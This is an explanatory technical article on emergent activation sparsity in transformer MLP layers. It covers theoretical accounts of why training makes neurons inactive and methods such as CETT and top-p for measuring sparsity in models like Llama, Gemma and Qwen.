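# Emergent activation sparsity in dense transformers and what it implies for enforced sparsity

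## Background: neurons, activation sparsity and polysemanticity

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately through a wide middle layer of units called neurons. On any one token, most of these neurons typically output zero or close to it, a pattern called activation sparsity. Sparsity is emergent when ordinary training produces it, and enforced when the architecture or the training loss imposes it. Ordinary training optimizes for good predictions and has no term that favours inactive neurons, but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sparsity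 still appears in recent models as well as older ones.

One reason to enforce sparsity is speed, since a computer can skip inactive neurons, and the other is to make the model easier to understand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on each token. The idea is that a neuron that can fire so rarely has to specialise, which lets a person work out what it does. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had earlier tried enforcing sparsity but gave up on it because their sparse neurons still mixed unrelated meanings.

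The natural comparison is with a dense transformer, an ordinary transformer that computes every neuron for every token and has no rule imposing sparsity. If training already makes most of its neurons inactive on each token, how much does enforcing more sparsity help us understand the model?

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The input to an MLP layer is a vector x, a list of numbers that stands for one token in its context. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, a study of how widely emergent sparsity occurs, write the layer's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

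$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here N is the number of neurons. The vector k_i is neuron i's input direction, and the dot product k_i · x is large when x points the same way as k_i. The activation function σ turns that number into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output direction v_i, scaled by the activation, to the layer's output. Training fixes k_i and v_i, so only the activations change from token to token. If a neuron's activation is zero on a token, removing the neuron would not change the layer's output for that token.

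The letters stand for "key" and "value". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text and that the matching value encodes which tokens tend to come next. The formula holds whether or not this conjecture about the vectors' contents is right. The conjecture explains why people who study neurons look at both the inputs on which a neuron fires and the predictions it then makes more likely.

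### Why look at single neurons at all

The N activations form a vector, which can be described with any set of axes, so preferring the neurons as axes needs a reason. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes those axes special. In an MLP layer, σ does this because it acts on each neuron's value separately.

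For example, suppose σ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its inputs for two neurons are (1, −1), the result is (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying σ, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two sets of axes are not interchangeable because applying σ in each gives a different result.

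*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the only changes of axes compatible with this function are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither operation changes the number of active neurons. The size of an activation is less meaningful than this count, because doubling k_i and halving v_i doubles the activation without changing the layer's output.

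Godfrey and colleagues also looked for a practical consequence in image networks. Earlier work had found that single neurons match human concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. In Godfrey and colleagues' experiments, this advantage disappeared at layers whose output did not pass through an activation function. All this makes neurons a reasonable place to look for interpretable concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents just one.

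The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to, has no such units, at least by design. Layers read and write through linear maps, so one can rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation to the surrounding matrices, and get a model that computes the same function in entirely different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a 200-million-parameter model, after removing a slight axis dependence from its normalisation step, and the loss barely changed.

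The same three researchers found, however, that a few residual-stream coordinates in trained models take on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. More recently, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit of one language model to the best-correlated unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Residual-stream coordinates are therefore slightly better than arbitrary, but that is a weak reason to inspect them one at a time.

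### Activation functions and exact zeros

The activation function σ determines whether a neuron can output exactly zero. The original transformer used ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smooth functions that closely match ReLU for large positive and large negative inputs, but return negative values for moderate negative inputs. At an input of −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27.

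Most current models add a further change, the gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which each neuron takes two readings of the input. One passes through an activation function and acts as a gate, and the neuron multiplies the other by it:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. In the table, z is the one reading of an ungated neuron, and g and u are the two readings of a gated neuron.

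| Type of neuron | Activation | Exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Yes, whenever z ≤ 0 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | Only at z = 0 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e^−z) | Only at z = 0 |
| ReGLU (gated, ReLU) | max(0, g) · u | Yes, whenever g ≤ 0 |
| SwiGLU (gated, SiLU) | SiLU(g) · u | Only if g or u is 0 |

In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU and with SiLU. After the activation function, 94.8% of values were zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Some of the ReLU zeros came from dead neurons, whose input weights had shrunk to almost nothing, so the 94.8% figure overstates how often neurons switched off selectively.

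Developers moved away from ReLU because the alternatives predict text better. In the experiment by Lomeli and colleagues, the validation loss was 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU (lower is better). A plausible reason is that ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a neuron stuck there receives no training signal. Shazeer's results suggest that gating helped more than smoothness in his setting. Without gating, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.679 with GELU and 1.677 with ReLU. With gating, it fell to 1.645 for ReGLU, which keeps ReLU's exact zeros, and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

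*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Neuron activations in such models are almost never exactly zero, so measuring sparsity requires choosing a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) mentions two attempts to restore exact zeros: squared ReLU and dReLU, a gated design that applies ReLU to both of a neuron's input projections.

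A gated neuron has two input directions, g_i and u_i, and its activation can be negative, in which case it writes the opposite of v_i. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They find that when the activation is strong, each unit has a single effective input direction, which is roughly the sum of g_i and u_i for one sign and their difference for the other. A gated neuron can therefore still be described by one input direction and one output direction for each sign.

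### Active fraction and firing rate

The active fraction is the share of a layer's neurons that are active on a given token. In a ReLU layer, a neuron is active when its output is above zero. T5-Base, a Google language model that Li and colleagues trained with ReLU, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. On average, 2.7% of them, or about 83, are active on a token.

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Averaging the firing rate over all neurons in a layer gives the same number as averaging the active fraction over all tokens in the same texts, because both count the same pairs of neuron and token. But an average active fraction of 3% could mean that three neurons in every hundred are always on while the rest never fire, or that every neuron fires on its own 3% of tokens. In the first case, which neurons are active would reveal nothing about the input. Li and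 colleagues measured neurons one by one and confirmed that T5-Base is much closer to the second case.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A low firing rate shows that a neuron is selective, but not what it responds to. Researchers describe this in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "text in French". The term is loosely defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

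A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. We can infer very little about a token from the fact that this neuron is active on it.

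One hypothesis for why such neurons exist is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. A space with N dimensions can hold only N directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular, so each feature can have its own direction. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and when one is active its neighbours also appear weakly active. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two neighbours are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored more of them along overlapping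 directions.

Polysemanticity is an observable property of a neuron, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Bricken and colleagues argue that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, and they base their case against enforced sparsity on this.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. SAEs became researchers' standard comparison for neurons partly because these entries can lie along any direction, including directions that superposition spreads over many neurons. The entries have also scored better than neurons on automated tests of how well a short description fits a unit.

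In the 512-neuron model, for instance, an SAE learned a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. No single neuron corresponds to this feature. Its direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed it.

The advantage of SAEs may be smaller than such examples suggest. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) note that an SAE and an MLP layer perform almost the same operation, a weighted sum of stored vectors. They found that the two scored in a similar range on a standard set of tests.

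### Three things "sparse" can mean

So far, "sparse" has meant that few neurons are active for any given token. The set of active neurons changes from one token to the next.

Sparsity can also mean that few of a model's weights are nonzero. Weights are the model's fixed connections, so this kind of sparsity is the same for every input. A neuron in such a model has few incoming and outgoing connections, however often it fires. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) enforces this kind of sparsity.

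"Sparse" has another meaning when applied to circuits. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on some task, and it is sparse if it contains few units. To test a circuit, researchers typically hold every unit outside it at its average activation and check whether the model still gives the same answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. Circuits built from neurons were also about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which no activation function singles out. This is good evidence that the privileged basis matters in a real language model.

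Llama 3.1 8B, a dense transformer with SwiGLU neurons, has a sparse circuit for this task, even though almost none of its activations are exactly zero and its training did not force its weights to be zero. Small circuits alone therefore don't show that a model has sparse activations or sparse weights. These kinds of sparsity can also occur together. In the weight-sparse models, raising the share of zero weights also made the residual stream activations sparser.

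## How ordinary training makes MLP layers sparse

Before training, about half of the neurons in a ReLU layer are active on any token, because random weights make a neuron's input positive about as often as negative. Li and colleagues tracked T5-Base while it learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. Over 100,000 training steps, the average share of active neurons fell from about 50% to 2.7%, dropping quickly at first and then staying fairly stable. At the end, the sparsest of the model's 24 MLP layers had 1.1% of its neurons active and the densest had 12.0%.

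Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, had already found that 90% of inputs to a fine-tuned T5-Large activated fewer than 5% of its neurons. Li and colleagues found that the pattern extends to other models. The active fraction was 6.3% in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, and below 10% in BERT, an older language model. T5 was equally sparse on text it had not seen in training, and fine-tuning it to answer questions barely changed its sparsity. Larger models tended to be sparser.

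Convolutional image networks were less sparse, with more than 10% of activations nonzero in every layer. In the MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, the layers that mix information between image patches stayed more than 50% active, perhaps because they have only 384 neurons. A BERT model with the activation function tanh, which outputs zero only when its input is zero, did not become sparse at all.

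Li and colleagues also found that the inputs to BERT's activation function were centred on zero at the start of training. Their average soon became negative, which put most neurons below ReLU's threshold on most tokens. The same shift occurred with GELU, so it doesn't depend on ReLU's exact zeros, though those zeros make inactive neurons easy to count.

### Few of the zeros come from dead neurons

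Li and colleagues ruled out dead neurons as the cause of sparsity in T5-Base. They ran a pretrained copy on 409,600 tokens and recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens and 99% fired on more than 1%, so at least 92.5% fired on between 1% and 10%. A few fired on around half of all tokens.

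The other layers looked similar. One therefore could not shrink T5 by deleting the neurons that are inactive on a particular token, because other tokens need them. This result doesn't necessarily hold for other models, since some of the zeros in the ReLU model that Lomeli and colleagues trained came from dead neurons.

### Sparsity on meaningless data

One possible explanation for sparsity is that each neuron learns to detect one part of the structure in the data. Li and colleagues tested three versions of this idea by training ViT on altered copies of ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images.

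The first version attributes sparsity to the labels, which sort the images into categories and so might allow a compact representation. If this were right, replacing the labels with random ones should make the layers denser, but the active fraction fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. When all the labels were random, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but the active fraction stayed below 10% in every layer.

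Sparsity also emerges when the images have no regularity. Natural images vary far less than their number of pixels would allow, and a network could exploit this regularity even without useful labels. To test whether this explains the sparsity, Li and colleagues replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its activations nonzero.

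The remaining possibility was that the model had spare capacity, since a model larger than its task requires might be able to fit the data with only a few neurons at a time. To remove the spare capacity, Li and colleagues generated a new random image and a new random label for every training example, so the model had nothing to memorise. The first four layers again became sparser than in ordinary training, but in the fifth to eighth layers the active fraction rose to roughly 10% to 20%.

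The data clearly affect how sparse a layer becomes, most of all in the third experiment. But the active fraction never came close to the 50% of an untrained network, so none of the three hypotheses can be the whole explanation. All three experiments used an image classifier, so applying the conclusion to language models assumes that text would give similar results.

Li and colleagues found an even starker case when they trained small networks with a single layer of neurons on an unlimited supply of random images, each randomly assigned one of ten labels. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing, yet almost no neurons were active by the end of training. This makes sense because the images carry no information about the labels, so the network does best by giving the same output every time, which it does when every neuron in the layer is off.

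These experiments show that neurons can fire rarely even when trained on random pixels and random labels, which contain no meaningful categories to detect. A low active fraction in a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its neurons represent meaningful features, although they may still do so.

### Why the first training step lowers activations

Li and colleagues tentatively concluded that sparsity comes from the training process itself. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. They proved that, at the start of training, this direction tends to lower the activations of active neurons.

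The proof concerns a network that ends with a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer. Let p_i be the number that neuron i passes to ReLU, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the output directions v_i. The network's output is then Vσ(p). If y is the correct answer, the squared-error loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert V\sigma(p) - y \rVert^2$$

Suppose neuron i is active, so that σ(p_i) = p_i. A small increase in p_i moves the output along v_i and changes the loss at the rate

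$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot (V\sigma(p) - y) = \sigma(p_i)\lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(p_j)\, v_i \cdot v_j - v_i \cdot y$$

Before training, the output directions are random. They average to zero, are uncorrelated with one another and have no connection to y. If we average over all the random values V could have taken, the second and third terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = \sigma(p_i)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0$$

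A positive value means that raising the activation would increase the loss, so gradient descent lowers it.

For example, suppose a network has a single neuron with an activation of 2 and an output weight equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the correct output is 3. If the weight is 1, the network outputs 2, which is too low. The gradient is −1, so descent raises the activation. If the weight is −1, the network outputs −2 and the gradient is 5, so descent lowers the activation. The average gradient is 2, which matches the formula. A randomly oriented neuron sometimes helps, but on average it adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce that noise is to lower the neuron's activation. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, assuming that the entries of V are independent.

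ReLU makes this process lopsided, because an example on which a neuron is inactive gives it no gradient that could push it back up.

The theorem covers only the network at initialization. After the first update, V depends on the correct answers, and the third term no longer averages to zero. Once training has adjusted a neuron's output direction to correct an error, v_i · (Vσ(p) − y) is negative and gradient descent raises the activation. The proof also applies only to the last layer of neurons, whereas T5 became sparse at every depth.

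Even at initialization, the expected gradient under squared error is proportional to the activation, so it gets smaller as the activation approaches zero. The theorem therefore explains why activations shrink, but not why so many of them end up at exactly zero.

### The flat-minima explanation

Later work looked for an influence that acts on every layer and throughout training. The main candidate is training's tendency to settle in flat minima, which are weight settings where the loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, a small change raises the loss steeply. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and many researchers think the resulting noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima more easily than flat ones.

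Inactive neurons are one way to make the loss flatter. If a neuron's input is well below ReLU's threshold, a slight change to its input direction k_i does not change the output at all. The more neurons are inactive, the fewer weights the loss is sensitive to.

Early evidence came from special cases. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, studied a training method that explicitly seeks flatness. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights, this switched off many activations completely. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that the mechanism can be more complicated in deep networks, especially those with self-attention and skip connections, which transformers have.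 Ordinary training also omits the initial move that raises the loss.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) studies training closer to standard practice, but in a diagonal linear network, a very simple model where each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. Sparse solutions required both large steps and the noise from random batches. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' small networks became sparser at higher learning rates.

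In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to deep networks. For transformers, however, their theorem assumed training with random perturbations, such as dropout. They also had to rule out other ways a network could become flatter without becoming sparser.

In 2026, some of the same researchers replaced this argument with an exact equation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, start from the gradient for each neuron's input direction. For a ReLU network that processes one token at a time, this gradient is

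$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\, x & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is active} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where a_i is the neuron's activation and x is the layer's input. Only active neurons contribute to the layer's total squared gradient. The total is therefore the number of active neurons multiplied by the average contribution of each one, and rearranging gives

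$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of active neurons}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \lVert \partial \ell / \partial k_i \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x\rVert^2 \left(\partial \ell/\partial a_i\right)^2 \mid a_i > 0\right]}$$

Peng and colleagues prove that, with cross-entropy loss, the numerator equals a quantity they call augmented flatness, which is lower when the loss is flatter. Augmented flatness is the sum of two measures of curvature, one for the loss and one for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

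The equation holds for networks of any depth and at any point in training, as long as the loss is smooth at every training example. It can't explain sparsity on its own, because it holds both for an untrained network with half its neurons active and for a trained one with 3% active. To explain the change, we need to know why the ratio falls during training.

Transformers require one more step, because every token passes through the same MLP weights and the gradients from different tokens can partly cancel. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring flatness in an imagined network where each token has its own copy of the weights. They acknowledge that this may seem somewhat distant from the flatness of the real network, but they show that it corresponds to robustness against noise added separately to each token's hidden values. Still, the usual argument that SGD prefers flat minima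 is about the real, shared weights, so it doesn't directly imply that SGD will flatten the imagined network.

### Tests of the explanation

Peng and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio while training ViT-Base with ReLU on two image datasets. The ratio fell, as it had to if the network was becoming sparser, but only because the denominator rose faster than the numerator. The numerator's rise means that the loss became less flat by their own measure, which fits poorly with the claim that a search for flatness drives sparsity. The measurements directly show that the loss became more sensitive to each active neuron, and that this sensitivity grew faster than total sensitivity.

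Late in training on ImageNet-1K, the larger of the two datasets, the active fraction began to rise again. Peng and colleagues suspect that the normalisation step before each MLP layer is the cause. This step multiplies the layer's inputs by learned factors, and if those factors shrink, the denominator shrinks too.

A second experiment separates zero output from zero slope, which always occur together in ReLU. Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero, and used them in a vision transformer. In most of the deeper MLP layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero, even though at least 70% of the activations in most layers were nonzero. Training had moved neurons to where they were insensitive to small changes in their inputs, even when their outputs were nonzero.

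This is the most informative of the tests because it counts against the idea that training simply shrinks activations. It suggests that ReLU layers become sparse because ReLU's output happens to be zero where the function is flat. However, these models also had extra trainable biases, which Peng and colleagues added to strengthen the effect.

They also tried to make networks sparser by changing the parts of the ratio. They kept the normalisation factors at 1 or above, to keep the MLP inputs large. They gave each token position its own trainable bias before every MLP layer, to add gradient noise and encourage flatness. They also replaced ReLU with a function whose slope starts at 1 and increases with the input. Together, these changes reduced ViT-Base's active fraction on test images from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%.

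The result matches the theory's prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the activation function could affect sparsity for other reasons and the three changes were not equally important in every model. In T5-Base, limiting the normalisation factors made little difference, although the active fraction still fell substantially.

Peng and colleagues say they cannot yet explain theoretically why the two parts of the ratio change as they do. A network could also become flatter by making the loss less sensitive to each active neuron, without switching any neurons off. They conjecture that gradient descent soon exhausts this option by aligning the weights of successive layers, which leaves sparsity as the main way to become flatter still. They call this a sketch and leave the proof to future work.

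It is also unclear how sparse a given model will become. Peng and colleagues trained an unmodified T5-Base for 100,000 steps, as Li and colleagues had, and about 30% of its neurons were active at the end, compared with 2.7% in the earlier study. Li and colleagues used the Adafactor optimizer with dropout, while Peng and colleagues used AdamW without dropout and prepared the text differently. Any of these differences could have contributed to the elevenfold gap, and neither the theorem about initialization nor the flat-minima equation predicts its size.

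## Measuring sparsity in modern models, and whether it grows with scale

No theory yet predicts how sparse a given model will become, so researchers have to measure it. Counting zero activations works for ReLU models but not for most current ones.

### Why counting zeros fails for SiLU and GELU

*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of neuron activations that were exactly zero in several language models. The share was 96% to 97% in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta. It was 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SwiGLU.

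They then replaced the activation function in Falcon and Llama with ReLU and trained each model on another 30 billion tokens. Afterward, 94% of Falcon's activations and 62% of Llama's were zero, while average accuracy on nine tasks fell by less than two points. The inputs to the activation function hardly changed during this training. Falcon's neurons must therefore have already been receiving negative inputs on most tokens, which GELU turned into small negative numbers instead of zeros. The original count of 1% resulted from the shape of GELU and was a poor measure of how selective the neurons were.

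Treating every activation below some small threshold as inactive would delete negative activations that matter, because SiLU's output can be as low as −0.28. Using absolute values avoids that problem, but activations are larger in some layers than in others, so it is hard to find one threshold that suits every layer. The size of an activation also depends on the arbitrary scaling of the neuron's weights.

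Two newer methods measure how many neurons a model can do without.

### CETT-PPL-1%

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, start from each neuron's contribution to the layer's output, n_i, which is its activation multiplied by its output direction. Suppose we drop the set D of all neurons whose contribution is shorter than some cut-off ε. The resulting error, relative to the layer's full output, is

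$$\text{CETT} = \frac{\lVert \sum_{i \in D} n_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i \rVert}, \qquad D = \{\, i : \lVert n_i \rVert < \varepsilon \,\}$$

The abbreviation, which comes from earlier work, stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". The full method searches for the largest error that does almost no harm:

1. Pick a CETT value between 0 and 1.
2. In each layer, find the cut-off ε that produces this error. The cut-offs differ between layers, but the relative error is the same.
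3. Run the model without the dropped neurons and measure its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss.
4. If perplexity has risen by less than 1%, try a larger CETT value. If it has risen by more, try a smaller one. Repeat until the rise is 1%.

The sparsity is the share of neurons dropped at the end. A 1% rise in perplexity adds about 0.01 to the loss, roughly a quarter of the gap between the ReLU and SiLU versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier. Luo and colleagues found that allowing a 1% rise lowered average scores by 0.16 points on commonsense questions and 0.30 points on reading comprehension. Allowing a 5% rise lowered the reading comprehension average by 2.2 points.

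The method also changes the result for ReLU models. In one with 0.8 billion parameters, the active fraction was 61% lower than when measured by counting zeros, so most of the neurons with nonzero outputs were dispensable.

### Top-p and critical sparsity

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a simpler rule called top-p. For each token, it keeps the largest activations, ignoring their signs, until they account for at least a fraction p of the total:

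$$\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} |a_i| \;\ge\; p \sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i|$$

It sets the rest to zero. For example, take a layer with eight neurons and the activations

$$a = (4,\; -3,\; 1.5,\; 0.5,\; -0.4,\; 0.3,\; 0.2,\; -0.1)$$

The absolute values add up to 10, so p = 0.8 requires a total of at least 8. The two largest add up to 7 and the three largest to 8.5, so the rule keeps three neurons and drops five.

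| p | Activations kept | Sum of absolute values | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4, −3, 1.5, 0.5 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4, −3, 1.5 | 8.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 4, −3 | 7.0 | 75% |

The next step is to apply the rule in every layer at a range of values for p and test the model at each one. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Suppose the full model answers 60% of questions correctly, which puts the threshold at 59.4%. If the model scores 59.7% at p = 0.9, 59.5% at p = 0.8 and 58% at p = 0.7, its critical sparsity is the sparsity at p = 0.8, which is 62.5%.

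Top-p needs no training or calibration, but it ranks neurons by their activations alone, so its choices depend on how each neuron's weights are scaled. CETT avoids this because it accounts for the output direction. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because methods tuned to particular layers may be able to drop more.

### Dispensable neurons are not always silent

Both methods measure how much of a model one can drop, which is different from how much of it is inactive. None of the eight activations in the example is zero, yet at p = 0.7 the rule drops a neuron with an activation of 1.5, more than a third of the largest value. That neuron is responding to something in the input, even if the model can answer test questions without it.

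With a 1% tolerance, the cut-off can also exclude neurons that are important but rarely needed. If a group of neurons matters for only one question in 200, dropping it barely changes average accuracy. Someone who wants to know everything a model represents can't safely ignore the neurons below the cut-off.

Measured sparsity also depends on the test. Szatkowski and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, had a critical sparsity of 83% on questions about everyday physical situations and 51% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, too, can give different values for the same model on different texts.

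### How sparse current models are

The clearest recent figures come from models that use squared ReLU, which still gives exact zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of saving memory during training, measured Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model that combines MLP layers, attention layers and Mamba layers (an alternative to attention). Over about a million tokens of web text, 92.7% of the model's neuron activations were zero. This share varied little between batches, but it ranged from 86.5% to 97.2% across the layers the paper lists.

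Nemotron has 24 MLP layers with 21,504 neurons each. On an average token, about 1,560 neurons are active per layer, or 37,500 in the whole model. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter transformer with squared ReLU, and its sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

Luo and colleagues report 93.5% sparsity for a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters. This is the limit of their fitted curve with unlimited training data, but the curve puts the model almost exactly there after its 800 billion training tokens. The figure is not directly comparable with Nemotron's because it counts neurons that are active but dispensable towards sparsity. If the two methods differed as much for this model as they did for the 0.8-billion-parameter one, about 17% of its neurons would have nonzero outputs.

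Models trained with an explicit penalty on activations can be far sparser. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports fewer than 30 active neurons per layer on average in such models.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, three families of gated models without exact zeros. They applied top-p separately to four vectors. In the table, "neurons" refers to the full activations, σ(g_i · x)(u_i · x); "gate" to the first factor; "up-projection" to the second; and "input" to the layer's input vector, x. All values are for models before instruction tuning, averaged over the test tasks.

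| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons | Gate | Up-projection | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
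| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 8,192 | 49.6% | 25.5% | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 46.5% | 17.2% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8,960 | 50.5% | 25.9% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 18,944 | 61.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 13,824 | 71.7% | 48.0% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
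| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 54.1% |

In every model, one can drop more neurons than entries of any other kind. But the input column shows that one can also delete 28% to 54% of the input coordinates with almost no loss in performance, even though no activation function selects among them. Critical sparsity therefore partly measures a general robustness to deleting small numbers, which is unrelated to whether neurons are selective.

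Instruction tuning can shift the result by about ten percentage points without changing the model's size. It raised the figure for neurons from 74.1% to 84.1% in the largest Gemma model, but lowered it from 71.2% to 59.8% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

### The evidence that larger models are sparser

Li and colleagues first claimed that sparsity grows with scale, and some later work treats this as established. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), for instance, cites them for the claim that the effect becomes more pronounced as models grow.

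Li and colleagues varied the depth and width of a standard T5 model separately, keeping everything else fixed. They described the deeper models as "arguably sparser". In the 32-layer model, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, a level that no layer of the shallower models reached. They varied width by changing the number of neurons in each MLP layer. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but more active neurons in total.

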